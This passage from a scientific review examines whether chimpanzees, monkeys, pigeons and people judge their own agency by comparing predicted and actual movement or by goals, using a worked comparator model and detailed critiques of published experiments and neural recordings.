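Divide a movement into short steps. At each step the animal has a predicted displacement p, meaning how far and in which direction its own cursor should have gone. It also sees a displacement s for each cursor on the screen. The comparator squares the distance between p and s, adds up the squares for each cursor, and picks the cursor with the smaller total:

E = Σ |p − s|²

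If every step has length 1 and a cursor's step makes an angle φ with the predicted step, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 2cos φ, or 2 − 2cos φ. This is 0 when the steps point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite.

Predictions are never exact, so suppose each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each axis of the screen. This adds a variance of 0.09 per axis, or 0.18 in total, to the expected squared distance. The noise pushes the prediction towards a cursor's step as often as away from it, so it has no other effect on the average. The expected error per step is therefore 2 − 2cos φ + 0.18.

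| Cursor | 2 − 2cos φ, on average | Expected error per step |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's own | 0 | 0.18 |
| A replay heading 20 degrees off the animal's path | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| The animal's own, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| One that matches half the time and is otherwise unrelated | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| An unrelated cursor | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| An opposite cursor | 4.00 | 4.18 |

The unrelated cursor gets 2.00 because its direction is as likely to be near the predicted direction as far from it, so cos φ averages zero. The half-matching cursor gets 1.00, the average of 0 and 2.

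The same formula gives the chance of a correct choice. If the two cursors' steps lie a distance δ apart, the gap between their totals grows by an average of δ² per step, with a random spread of 0.6δ times the square root of the number of steps. After N steps, the comparator picks the right cursor with probability Φ(δ√N / 0.6), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Against a replay 20 degrees off, δ is 0.35, so the comparator is correct about 72 percent of the time after one step and about 97 percent after ten. Against an opposite cursor, one step is almost always enough.

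### Ranking the monkeys' distractors

The opposite cursor has the largest expected error of the three distractors in Couchman's 2015 study, so the monkeys should have found it the easiest to reject, and they did.

The formula also predicts that, of the other two distractors, the random cursor will be easier to reject than the one that partly matches the joystick. If a monkey found the partly matching cursor easier to reject, that would be evidence against the comparator, unless the monkey was noticing something visibly odd about how that cursor moved.

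At a noise of 0.3, the size of the advantage is hard to explain with a comparator. After only five steps, the comparator would be right more than 95 percent of the time against all three distractors, leaving almost no room for scores to be higher against the opposite cursor. With ten times as much noise, the expected scores after five steps are roughly 77 percent against the opposite cursor, 70 against the random one and 64 against the half-matching one. So if the monkeys were using a comparator, either it was noisy or they watched the cursors only briefly. Forgetting the answer before the list of icons appeared would not produce the same pattern, because it would lower all three scores together.

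### Two cursors heading for one target

Kaneko and Tomonaga concluded that chimpanzees judge control mainly by the goal, because their animals struggled when the distractor moved towards the target. But the comparator, which has no information about targets, would also do poorly on these trials.

Two cursors that approach the same target from the same side move in nearly the same direction. If the distractor's path is 20 degrees off the path of the chimpanzee's own cursor, the gap between the two cursors' expected errors is 0.12 per step, compared with 2.00 for an unrelated distractor. The comparator then needs about 17 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. This would explain why the chimpanzees in the 2010 conference report by Kaneko and Tomonaga took longer to find their own cursor on such trials.

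People did well on these trials, and the comparator can also explain this if people predict more precisely than chimpanzees. Suppose the noise is 0.6 per axis for chimpanzees and 0.1 for people, and both watch for ten steps. Chimpanzees would then be right about 82 percent of the time against the 20-degree distractor and almost always right against an unrelated one. People would be almost always right against both. The species would differ in how precisely they predict, and neither would need to use goals.

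Some evidence goes against this explanation. Kaneko and Tomonaga found in 2014 that chimpanzees and people adjust their reaching in similar ways when the feedback is wrong, which would be surprising if chimpanzees' predictions were six times as noisy as people's. However, the predictions that guide a reach may not be the ones that guide a choice between two dots.

The angle between the cursors affected how useful the path was to the chimpanzees, so a cleaner experiment would control that angle. In one condition, two cursors could approach the same target from opposite sides, which would make them easy to tell apart by path but hard to tell apart by goal. In another, they could move side by side towards different targets, which would make them hard to tell apart by path but easy to tell apart by goal. A chimpanzee that failed in the first condition and succeeded in the second would be judging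 by goals.

### Delays and tilts

Kaneko and Tomonaga's best chimpanzee did badly under slight delays and under tilts, but the comparator should be much more forgiving.

If the researchers rotate her cursor by 45 degrees, its expected error rises from 0.18 to 0.77, still far below the 2.18 of an unrelated replay. She would make a mistake mainly when the replay moved closer to her predicted direction than her own rotated cursor did. If replays move in every direction equally often, that happens on a quarter of trials, so she should still be right about 75 percent of the time. Her accuracy would not fall to chance until the rotation reached 90 degrees.

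A delay should disrupt the match even less. When the hand starts to move, a delayed cursor stays still, which adds an error of 1 for each step of the delay. If the hand moves in a straight line at constant speed, the cursor then matches the prediction until the hand stops. After that, the error grows by 1 for each step the cursor keeps moving. A two-step delay therefore produces a total error of 4, while an unrelated replay adds 2 at every step and reaches 40 over a 20-step movement.

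The formula can produce worse results if the replay usually moved in nearly the same direction as she did. A replay 20 degrees off has an error of 0.30, lower than the 0.77 for her own cursor under a 45-degree tilt, so she would choose wrongly almost every time. This could have happened if the targets on the replayed trials were close to the current ones.

She might instead have watched one cursor, touched it if it followed her hand closely enough, and otherwise touched the other. Under a distortion, neither cursor would follow closely enough, so her choice would depend on which one she watched. Her accuracy would then fall to 50 percent, but not below it.

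Judging by the goal would also explain a score below chance. If she doesn't correct for the tilt, her own cursor goes past the target, while the replay, which comes from a successful run, may well head toward a current target. She would then choose the cursor that seemed to do what she wanted. If the below-chance score was more than luck, this would fit the goal interpretation of the 2012 study.

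### Command, hand or goal

The formula does not specify where the prediction p comes from. It could come from the motor command, through an efference copy and a forward model. It could also come from the hand, if the animal feels or sees its hand roll the ball left and expects the cursor to go left, or from the goal, if the animal wants the cursor to reach a target and expects each step to bring it closer.

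The three versions predict the same result whenever the animal moves voluntarily, watches its hand, and gets the cursor where it wants, as happened on nearly every trial in the cursor studies. Disconnecting the trackball doesn't distinguish them either, because it breaks the match in all three.

Passive movement would separate the motor command from the movement of the hand. If a motor rolled the ball under the animal's palm, an animal that predicts the cursor's movement from its command would have to guess, while one that predicts it from the hand's movement would do as well as usual. An animal that predicts it from the goal would have to guess if the motor rolled the ball aimlessly, but might do well if the motor happened to steer the cursor where the animal wanted it to go.

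Covering the trackball would hide the animal's hand without changing how the movement felt. If the animal still succeeded, it would not need to see its hand. If it also failed when something else moved its hand, it would most likely be relying on the motor command. To separate the command from the goal, the experimenter would have to make the cursor appear to hit the target after a movement that should have missed, and to miss after one that should have hit.

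No published cursor experiment with apes or monkeys appears to have included passive movement or a hidden hand. The delays and tilts don't separate the three kinds of prediction, because distorting the link between hand and cursor upsets all of them. Experiments with people have come much closer to separating the command from the goal.

### Goal against prediction in people

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, ran two experiments in which the command and the goal lead to different answers. Sixteen people in each experiment used a single quick pen stroke on a tablet to try to hit a target area on a screen. A cloak hid their arm, and the cursor was invisible during the stroke. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss. On some trials the colour was false, with green after a near miss or red after a hit.

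Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 (no control) to 100 (full control). If people compare the result with a prediction from the motor command, they should feel most responsible when the colour is accurate, even if it is red. If they compare the result with their goal, they should feel most responsible when the target turns green, whether or not they hit it. Schreiner and colleagues call this second account the ideomotor model, after the theory that people plan actions in terms of the effects they want to perceive.

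The results clearly supported the goal account. In the first experiment, the estimated effect of getting the intended colour was 10.4, while that of getting a true colour was −1.9, slightly opposite to what the comparator account predicts. The second experiment also gave false feedback on much larger misses and collected ratings immediately after the colour appeared, in case predictions fade quickly. Schreiner and colleagues compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another. Every comparison favoured the goal account by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰.

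A factor that large shows that the goal account is better than the comparator, but it doesn't show that predictions contribute nothing. In the second experiment, the estimated effect of true feedback was 0.6 for misses of up to 40 pixels, 4.6 for misses of 40 to 80 pixels and 6.9 for misses of 80 to 120 pixels. This rise would be expected if a forward model could detect large misses but not small ones. It might also come from unequal numbers of trials in the four combinations of movement and colour, because the researchers fitted the two contrasts in separate models.

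Schreiner and colleagues tested whether the size of the miss mattered and found strong evidence that it did not. But they modelled distance as a single effect across both colours, while a comparator predicts opposite effects for the two. After a bigger miss, a green target is more surprising and should reduce the feeling of responsibility, while a red target is less surprising and should increase it. These effects could cancel out when averaged. Testing whether the effect of distance differs between green and red targets would be more informative.

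The participants may also have had little basis for prediction. They missed the target on 69 percent of trials in the first experiment and 76 percent in the second. Schreiner and colleagues looked for slower responses after bad movements, a common sign that the brain has registered an error, and didn't find any. They suggest that errors were too frequent to cause slowing. But if the participants' brains hadn't registered the misses, the experiment compared goals with a very weak prediction.

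Schreiner and colleagues reply that a forward model too noisy to detect a clear miss would be of little use for judging control, and that defending the comparator this way makes it almost impossible to refute. Both points are fair, but the forward model could be good enough to detect a badly wrong movement and still be poor at detecting a miss of a few millimetres. The researchers deliberately avoided much larger errors, because people would then feel their arm going the wrong way.

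They also acknowledge that their results can't rule out a self-serving bias. People tend to take credit for good outcomes, and a green target is one. A study could test for this bias by sometimes asking participants to miss, so that a hit would be an unwanted result.

Other experiments suggest that people use goals and predictions together. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half of the trials, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. At the two longer delays, students felt more in control with this help, even though some of their key presses had no effect. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no difference to their sense of control.

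Wen and colleagues conclude that people rely on success to judge their control when the link between action and feedback is uncertain. This is plausible, but with a 100-millisecond delay the help didn't improve performance either, so there was no extra success for the students to notice. The experiment shows that success raises the feeling of control when the dot responds late, but leaves open what it does when the dot responds promptly.

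A goal can also reduce the feeling of control. In Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), *The influence of goals on sense of control*, 20 students steered a dot that followed 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of their key presses. They rated their control lower when they had to steer the dot into a square than when they pressed the keys freely, although the researchers had told them to ignore how well they were doing. Success therefore influenced their ratings, but the ratings still rose steeply with the share of key presses that worked, including on the trials without a goal.

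*The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* reports a similar result for simpler movements. Participants tapped a finger while a virtual hand tapped a virtual button, which made a click. The researchers delayed either the virtual hand or the click by up to 600 milliseconds, and delaying the click disturbed the sense of agency more.

The experiment by Caspar and colleagues with the robot hand suggests the opposite, since a wrong movement on the way to the expected tone removed the tone's advantage. They measured agency by judgements of time instead of direct questions because, they argued, people who know how an action turned out tend to reconstruct a story in which they were in control. If so, the ratings of Schreiner and colleagues would exaggerate the role of the goal. Schreiner and colleagues answer that researchers have recently questioned whether judgements of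 time measure agency at all.

They also use "goal" in different senses. Schreiner and colleagues accept that people have goals for the movement itself, such as seeing the cursor travel in a straight line. When the cursor is visible, a deviation from the path conflicts with both the motor prediction and that goal, so the two accounts predict the same result. Schreiner and colleagues therefore hid the cursor and the arm. The chimpanzees and monkeys could see their cursors throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the animals were comparing the screen with a motor prediction or with a detailed picture of what they wanted to see.

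### Pigeons that reported their own pecks

If a comparator is enough, animals only distantly related to primates should be able to pass a test of this kind. Peter Killeen reported in 1978 that pigeons could. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, describe his procedure and repeat it with changes. A pigeon pecked at a lit key. Sometimes a peck turned the key off, and sometimes the computer did, regardless of the pecking. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right one earned food if the bird had turned off the first key, and pecking the left one earned food if the computer had. Killeen's pigeons were correct on 80 to 90 percent of trials.

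The time since the last peck was an important cue, and the shorter it was, the more likely the bird was to choose the key for "I did it". A rule based on timing alone can produce scores like those of Killeen's pigeons. Suppose a pigeon chooses that key whenever the light goes off within w seconds of its last peck. It is right every time it caused the change. If it pecks at random moments, r times a second on average, it is right about the computer's changes with probability e^(−rw), the chance that no peck fell within the window. Its overall score is (1 + e^(−rw))/2. With a window of a quarter of a second, the score is about 89 percent at one peck a second and 80 percent at two.

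Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested six pigeons. The birds were fairly accurate when the event was the key light going off, less accurate when it was a three-second blackout, and close to chance when it was three seconds of food. Extra training did not raise accuracy on the food trials to the level of the others. When the computer had caused the event, the birds were generally more accurate if more time had passed since their last peck, although most of these trends were not statistically reliable.

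The pigeons did worse after food than after a blackout, which suggests that whatever they used to keep track of the answer was easily disrupted. Both kept them waiting for three seconds, so the wait alone doesn't explain the difference. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that a pigeon might bridge the wait with its body, for example by turning towards the correct side key as soon as the light goes off. Eating would force it to turn away and lose its place. Such a bird would accurately report what it caused without remembering having caused it.

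Killeen's pigeons also tended to choose whichever answer earned more food, and those in the replication favoured the right-hand key whatever it stood for. A high score on one kind of trial can therefore come from a preference for that answer. The same applies to chimpanzees and monkeys working for treats, so experimenters have to balance the rewards and the positions of the answers.

The meaning of the primate results depends on whether sorting events by their timing, as the pigeons did, counts as a sense of agency. If it does, the ability may be common among animals, and the chimpanzees' and monkeys' success is little evidence of a self that is special to primates. Otherwise, researchers need to show that the primates were doing more than a similar sort of matching. A cursor task demands more than a light task, because the animal has to follow direction as well as timing while two things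 move at once, but the formula at the start of this section also handles direction.

Killeen's test also used single events, unlike the two-cursor test, since the pigeon had to classify each change as caused by its own action or not.

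## Can monkeys classify and remember events as their own doing?

Rhesus monkeys can learn to sort single events by whether they caused them, and some can still report their own part in an event several seconds after it ends. Both tasks use single events, as Killeen's test with pigeons did, so a monkey can't just choose whichever of two cursors better matches its movements. A monkey that answers after the screen has gone blank must also keep something in memory. The monkeys' memory reports were much weaker when they couldn't predict the question.

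### Sorting launches by who caused them

In *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys* (2021), J. David Smith, Barbara Church and four colleagues tested people and rhesus monkeys on single events. Something launched on a screen, and the participant's button press either controlled the launch or did not. Participants learned by trial and error to sort these events into categories.

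The people received minimal instructions that didn't mention agency, and the monkeys received none, so both had to discover for themselves that the categories depended on their own role. Human volunteers in cursor studies, by contrast, usually know from the start that they are looking for the cursor they control.

After the learning phase, the human participants described the categories in their own words, and the researchers noted who mentioned being in control. Across three experiments, those who mentioned it did far better than the others, who rarely beat chance. Smith and colleagues conclude that thinking in terms of agency improved performance. But participants may instead have mentioned control because they had already worked out the rule. An experimenter could test this by suggesting the idea of agency to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

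Among the people who mentioned their own control, accuracy also depended heavily on the delay between the button press and the launch. The other participants didn't show this pattern. In the final experiment, monkeys did the task, and both their accuracy and the way it varied with the delay resembled the people's results. The researchers conclude that some nonhuman animals may use self-agency as a cue.

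### Timing or a concept of agency?

A monkey using only a timing rule, with no idea of itself as a cause, could still reject computer-triggered launches more accurately at longer delays. Suppose it treats a launch as its own if the launch seems to come within 400 milliseconds of the press, and its estimate of the interval has a random error with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. It would then correctly reject about 7 percent of the computer's launches at a delay of 100 milliseconds, half at 400 milliseconds, and about 98 percent at 800 milliseconds.

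A monkey that ignored its own press and looked for a difference in the launches themselves would be about equally accurate at every interval between press and launch. A change in accuracy with the interval is therefore good evidence that a participant is using the relation between the two. It is much weaker evidence about how the participant understands that relation, because a participant thinking "I did that" and one applying the rule "a launch soon after a press goes in this category" would show the same pattern.

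The human data can't distinguish sensitivity to timing from a concept of agency, because a person who notices that launches follow her press will say that she caused them. She is unlikely to describe the rule as an interval in milliseconds. An animal, however, might have one without the other.

People can still judge that they caused an event when it comes seconds after their action. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of human-machine interaction, lists seven studies in which the sense of agency declined gradually as the delay between action and effect grew. But in *Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display*, in which people controlled a display with their eyes, participants still attributed control to themselves at delays of four seconds, although their "self" answers became less common at around 200 milliseconds. The proposed explanation is that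 a short delay disrupts the immediate feeling of agency, but people can still judge that they were the cause, as when someone calls a lift and hears it arrive several seconds later.

Human participants in such studies often have a reason to treat a delay as evidence that they did not cause an event. In *Perceptual training modifies temporal sensitivity and a sense of agency*, people pressed the space bar and a circle appeared up to 1.4 seconds later. The experimenters had told them that the computer would sometimes cancel the press and trigger the circle itself at a random interval, so a late circle suggested that the computer had triggered it. Experimenters cannot explain this to a monkey, so it has to learn from its rewards what a delay means.

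Changing what the button does would be a better test. An experimenter could let the monkeys press freely for a while, without sorting or rewards, on a button that always took two seconds to work, and then resume the sorting task. A monkey that had learned what its press now did should start to classify launches that came two seconds later as its own and reject the prompt ones, whereas a monkey that had only learned to put prompt launches in one category should carry on as before.

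Another approach would be to ask the same monkeys both whether each launch was late and whether they caused it. If a monkey's two answers always changed at the same delay, its "mine" category might mean only that the launch was prompt. *The relationship and difference between delay detection ability and judgment* made this kind of comparison in 58 young adults, who pressed a button that made a moving square jump after a delay of up to one second.

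### Reporting a past action with symbols

Timing explains less when the animal has to answer well after the event. Hoffman (2012), in *A Comparative Assessment of How Rhesus Monkeys and 3- to 4-year-old Children*, tested whether monkeys at Georgia State University could remember if they had moved a picture or only watched it move. Psychologists call this source memory because it concerns where a memory came from. Witnesses use it to separate what they saw from what someone told them later.

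In a preliminary study, four monkeys each used a joystick on some trials to move a picture to a place on the screen that the computer had chosen. On other trials, the picture moved by itself and the monkey had to leave the joystick alone. The picture then disappeared, two icons appeared after a delay, and the monkey earned food by choosing the icon that stood for what had happened.

Hoffman removed possible shortcuts one at a time. She varied the positions of the icons so that a monkey couldn't learn to push left after moving the picture and right after watching it. She then made the picture move at the same speed on both kinds of trial, and later along the same path. Next, she required the monkeys to take their hand off the joystick after each event, since leaving it there could serve as a reminder. Finally, she lengthened the delay to ten seconds.

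The monkeys learned slowly. Gale, one of them, did 23,088 trials at the ten-second stage alone, and got 88 of the last 100 right. Murph got 76 and Willie 56. Hoffman reports that all the monkeys were above chance on their last 100 trials, but a monkey that guessed would get 56 or more right about one time in seven. Willie later scored 58 percent over 7,234 trials, which luck is unlikely to explain, but his memory for what he had done was clearly poor.

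Occasionally the monkeys took between one and three minutes to answer. Murph was right on 79 percent of 14 such trials and Chewie on 66 percent of 183. Chewie's result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not measure memory over the full delay. The monkeys set the delays themselves, and the icons were already on the screen while they waited. Chewie could have settled on an icon early and moved the joystick a minute later.

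### Stricter controls for the hand

In the main study, the monkeys had to push the joystick down to touch a large plus sign after every event, whether they had moved the picture or watched it, so their last hand movement was the same on both kinds of trial. The two icons appeared after a five-second delay.

All seven monkeys that did this version scored above chance over thousands of trials. The three with experience from the preliminary study scored 83, 79 and 72 percent, and the four newcomers scored between 57 and 68 percent. Chewie had scored 95 percent in the earlier version, so his drop to 79 suggests that hand position had been helping him. Gale and Murph scored about the same as before.

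Hoffman writes that four of the seven monkeys reached her criterion of 85 percent in three consecutive sessions. Her table of results doesn't fit this, because only one monkey, Gale, scored above 85 percent in the last session. It is safer to conclude that one monkey learned the task well, two learned it fairly well and the others learned a little.

The controls also leave two cues in place. In the later, combined version of the task, a picture that the monkey was supposed to move stayed still until the monkey touched the joystick, and it stopped whenever the monkey let go. Hoffman matched the speed and path of the pictures, but she doesn't describe matching these pauses. A monkey could have learned to choose one icon for pictures that paused and the other for pictures that moved continuously. A yoked control like the one Khvatov asks for would replay a trial the monkey had performed earlier,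 pauses included, while the monkey only watched. A monkey that judged by the pauses would wrongly report having moved the picture.

The other cue is the monkey's own activity. On trials when it moved the picture, it pushed the joystick for several seconds, and on the others it had to keep its hand away. It could answer correctly by remembering whether it had been pushing, even if it did not know that pushing moved the picture. Hoffman argues that her task goes beyond earlier experiments in which pigeons reported whether they had pecked, because her monkeys saw a picture move every time and had to remember who had moved it. But pushing and causing always went together in her task, and separating them would require trials on which the monkey pushed a disconnected joystick while the computer moved the picture.

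### When the monkey doesn't know the question

Because a monkey that always gets the same question can prepare for it, Hoffman combined the report about agency with four other memory tests of which photo had appeared, where it had gone, how long ago the event was, and whether the background had been bright or dim. Either 5 or 15 seconds after each event, the computer picked two of the five tests at random. Five monkeys completed an average of about 13,000 trials each.

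The table gives each monkey's score for the agency question, first when it was the only question and then when it was one of five possible questions. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Monkey | Only question | Unpredictable, asked first | Unpredictable, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale | 83% | 55% | 52% |
| Chewie | 79% | 55% | 52% |
| Murph | 72% | 61% | 54% |
| Luke | 68% | not tested | not tested |
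| Han | 63% | not tested | not tested |
| Obi | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| Lou | 57% | 54% | 52% |

If a monkey either remembers the answer or guesses, the share of trials on which it remembers is twice its score minus one. By this measure, Gale remembered on 66 percent of trials when he could expect the question and on 10 percent when he couldn't. Murph, the best of the five on the unpredictable test, remembered on 22 percent. The monkeys were still paying attention, because they picked the right photo on 78 to 95 percent of trials and the right time interval on 76 to 90 percent. Memory for place also suffered, with scores between 52 and 64 percent.

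Hoffman counts two of the five monkeys as succeeding on the agency question in this format, although all five scored above chance in her table when the question came first. The lower count probably comes from an analysis of the last 500 trials, in which Murph scored 65 percent and Obi 59. Each monkey had only about 100 agency questions in those trials, and Obi's score falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Over the whole experiment, all five monkeys seem to have remembered something about their own role, but very little.

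The monkeys also preferred one answer, choosing the icon for watching on 64 percent of the first 500 trials. They were therefore right on 69 percent of the trials they had watched but only 41 percent of those they had performed. This means they reported moving the picture on 41 percent of the trials when they had moved it and 31 percent of those when they hadn't, and that difference of 10 percentage points is the evidence of memory. Hoffman suggests that watched trials may have been more memorable because the monkeys had to hold back from the joystick, but their preference for the watching icon is enough to explain why they were right more often on those trials.

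The combined test was also meant to show whether a monkey remembers an event as a whole or as separate facts. If the parts are stored together, getting one question right should make the monkey more likely to get the next one right. Gale and Murph showed this pattern only slightly. Gale's odds of a correct second answer rose by a factor of 1.13 after a correct first one, which would raise a score of 70 percent to about 72.5 percent. A monkey whose attention varied between trials would show the same pattern even if it stored the parts separately.

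The links between particular questions give even less support for a combined memory of agency. Hoffman analysed 20 ordered pairs of questions for each of the five monkeys, 100 comparisons in all. Three of the comparisons that involved agency passed the usual threshold for significance, and in all three a right answer to one question went with a wrong answer to the other. Murph and Obi, for example, were worse at reporting their own role after they correctly reported the place. About five of the 100 comparisons would pass the threshold by luck, so these negative links may be due to chance. Either way, they don't support Hoffman's conclusion that some monkeys integrate agency with the other features of an event.

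### What a comparator could do with a memory

A comparator, as described so far, gives its result during the movement. In Hoffman's task, the picture has disappeared and the hand has since made another movement, so there is nothing left to compare. The monkey must have remembered something from the event through the delay and connected it with an icon that has no natural relation to moving or watching.

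The comparator would need to store very little, however. It could check the picture against the moving hand and keep a single mark for "match" or "no match". After the delay, the monkey would need only the mark and a learned rule about which icon goes with it. If the mark disappeared at random with a half-life of h seconds, and the monkey guessed whenever it was gone, the monkey's score after t seconds would be (1 + 2^(−t/h))/2. A half-life of about 46 seconds would give Chewie's 66 percent at 75 seconds, his median delay on the slow trials.

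The monkey would not have to link this mark to a particular event, because each of Hoffman's trials contained only one event. A stricter test would show the monkey two pictures in succession, one moved by the monkey and one by the computer, and then require it to pick the one it had moved. A single mark would not identify the right picture, so the monkey would have to remember its own role as part of its memory of a particular picture.

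The monkeys also had reason to store the mark every time, since two-fifths of the trials included the agency question. Hoffman reviews an experiment in which Zentall and colleagues avoided this problem with pigeons. The birds first learned to choose a red or green key to report whether they had just pecked. Later, during a different task that didn't call for a report, the two keys sometimes appeared without warning. The pigeons chose correctly 71 percent of the time. Hoffman points out that they might have used the lingering feeling in their beaks, but they had no reason to prepare an answer.

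The psychologist Endel Tulving argued that episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past, requires a sense of oneself that extends through time. Hoffman thinks her monkeys' results meet this requirement "at least in a limited behavioral sense", and suggest that monkeys know of a self that is not limited to the present. The single mark is a problem for this argument because it would let a monkey report what it did five seconds ago without representing itself as the same individual who did it. In reply to a similar objection, Hoffman says that the monkeys respond flexibly to several kinds of question, and that critics could also explain human performance on memory tests by association. The reply works better for the questions about photos and time, on which the monkeys scored well, than for the question about agency.

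### Four-year-olds on the same task

Hoffman also tested 20 children aged three and a half to four and a half, most of them close to four. Children this age are a useful comparison because they have some language but are less likely than adults to rehearse an answer in words. Earlier research had also found that at about this age children begin to report reliably how they learned something.

An experimenter first demonstrated the game with a picture of a cat, explaining that sometimes the picture would move itself and sometimes the child would move it. Each child then did ten trials, answering two questions in each. When the agency question came first, the children were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 54 to 61 percent for the monkeys.

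This gap is weak evidence about which species remembers its own actions better. The experimenter kept the joystick behind the screen and brought it out on the child's turn, saying that the child got to move the picture. A child could answer correctly by remembering either those words or being handed the joystick. The monkeys had no such cues, and they learned what the icons meant only through rewards.

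The children also had less control than the monkeys. A monkey had to keep pushing the joystick to bring its picture to the end of the path. Young children found it hard to hold the joystick in one direction, so Hoffman changed the program to let any push start the picture, which then completed its path by itself. The children weren't told this and seemed to believe they were steering. Their reports show that they remembered which pictures they had seemed to move.

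On the other questions, the children and monkeys had nearly opposite difficulties. The children remembered whether the background was bright or dim on 68 percent of trials, while most of the monkeys were close to chance. But the children scored only 48 percent on how long they had waited, a question the monkeys answered well. The children tended to call both delays short, perhaps because a 15-second wait didn't seem long to them. The monkeys had needed thousands of trials to learn the difference.

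Acting seems to have helped both the monkeys and the children remember other details of the event. In their first 500 trials on the combined test, the monkeys picked the right photo 79 percent of the time when they had moved it and 71 percent when they had watched. The children did significantly better on the question about time when they had moved the picture. Adults often show a similar advantage for actions they perform themselves. This effect can be measured without asking about agency, so it doesn't depend on the animal having learned what an icon means.

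Extra attention could still explain the monkeys' advantage. Hoffman argues that it doesn't, because they scored above chance on both kinds of trial, but a monkey can attend closely enough to beat chance while watching and still attend more closely when it has to steer. The advantage also appeared on only one of the five questions, and a difference of that size would occur by chance in about one test out of 35. Giving the monkeys something to do with the joystick on the watched trials, such as holding it to one side while the computer moved the picture, would show whether the advantage comes from causing the movement or from being busy at the screen.

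## How do monkey brains separate self-caused signals from outside ones?

Some cells in a monkey's brain respond strongly when an outside force turns the animal's head and weakly when the animal makes the same turn itself. Other cells respond more weakly to the monkey's own calls than to recorded ones. These recordings are the best evidence that primate brains contain something like a comparator, and the head-turning studies include passive movement, which the cursor studies lacked. But the recordings were made while monkeys turned, looked or called, rather than while they chose between cursors.

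### Turning the head and having it turned

Nerve fibres from the inner ear respond to head rotation in the same way whether the monkey or something else causes it. Self-caused and outside rotations produce different responses at the next stage, in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem and the rostral fastigial nucleus, one of the cerebellum's output stations. Both areas help control posture.

In *The primate cerebellum selectively encodes unexpected self-motion*, Brooks and Cullen (2013) recorded 41 neurons in the fastigial nucleus. About half responded to head motion and the rest to body motion. They then separated the motor command from its sensory result in three steps.

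Researchers first moved the monkey using a speed profile copied from voluntary movements, so that it felt the motion without commanding it. They then released its head and let it turn by itself. The head-sensitive neurons fired 0.32 extra spikes per second for each degree per second of imposed rotation, but only 0.13 when the monkey made the movement. At 150 degrees per second, that is 48 extra spikes per second for an imposed turn and about 20 for a voluntary one.

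The experimenters then tested the command to move without the sensation of movement. As the monkey began to turn its head towards a target, they unexpectedly held the head still. The twisting force in its neck showed that it was trying to move, but the neurons kept firing at their resting rate. So the neurons' weak response to voluntary turns does not come from the command simply lowering their firing rate.

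Finally, the researchers rotated the monkey's whole body while it turned its head. The neurons responded to the imposed rotation about as strongly as when it occurred alone, but their response to the monkey's own movement stayed roughly 70 percent weaker. A general drop in sensitivity during voluntary movement would have weakened both responses.

### Changing what the command does

A forward model has to learn what each command will cause, so its predictions should go wrong when the body changes and improve with practice. Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, tested this with a motor that resisted a monkey's head movements. The monkey turned its head back and forth between two targets 50 degrees apart. After at least 20 normal turns, the motor began to resist, which cut the head's top speed by about half. Over the next 50 or so turns, the monkey learned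 to push harder and regained its usual speed. After that, the motor occasionally switched off for a trial without warning, and the head moved faster than normal. Eventually the researchers removed the resistance permanently.

The table shows how strongly the neurons responded in each phase, in extra spikes per second for each degree per second of head rotation.

| Phase | Fastigial nucleus | Vestibular nuclei |
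|---|---|---|
| An outside force turns the head | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The monkey turns its head, no resistance | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| First turns against the resistance | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| After about 50 turns | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Resistance unexpectedly off | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| After practice without resistance | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the resistance first began, the neurons responded to the monkey's own movement almost as if someone else had caused it. Their responses then weakened at about the same pace as the monkey recovered its speed.

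The unexpected trials without resistance are the strongest evidence that the brain's prediction changed during practice to include the resistance. After practice, the monkey was pushing harder than normal, so when the resistance was suddenly removed, its head reached about 280 degrees per second, roughly what such a strong push would have produced before the experiment. If the brain had still predicted speed from commands as it did before the experiment, it would have predicted this speed correctly and the neurons would have stayed quiet. Instead, they responded as strongly as they did to an outside force.

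These neurons do not, however, calculate the difference between predicted and actual movement, as the comparator formula for the cursors did. On the unexpected trials, the head moved about 110 degrees per second faster than usual. For outside forces, the neurons fired 0.35 extra spikes per second for each degree per second of head movement, so a neuron that encoded only the excess speed would have fired about 39 extra spikes per second. The measured rate was 0.33 for each degree per second of the full 280, or about 92 extra spikes per second. When the resistance first slowed the head below its expected speed, subtraction would have pushed firing below the resting rate, but firing rose. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons do not explicitly encode the difference.

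A better description is that a good match between prediction and feedback reduces a neuron's response to movement, and a mismatch increases it again. This also explains why the neurons were silent when the experimenters held the monkey's head, because the mismatch was large but there was no movement to respond to. The neurons still responded little to the monkey's own head turns while the whole animal was being rotated, possibly because the neck still moved as commanded, whereas the resistance changed the neck's movement.

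### Where the prediction comes from

The fastigial neurons receive much of their input from Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellum's outer layer. Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, recorded 63 of these cells in two rhesus monkeys. When the experimenters blocked head turns, 80 percent of the cells tested responded to attempts in at least one direction. On average, the response began about 20 milliseconds before the monkey's push, too early to depend on feedback from the neck.

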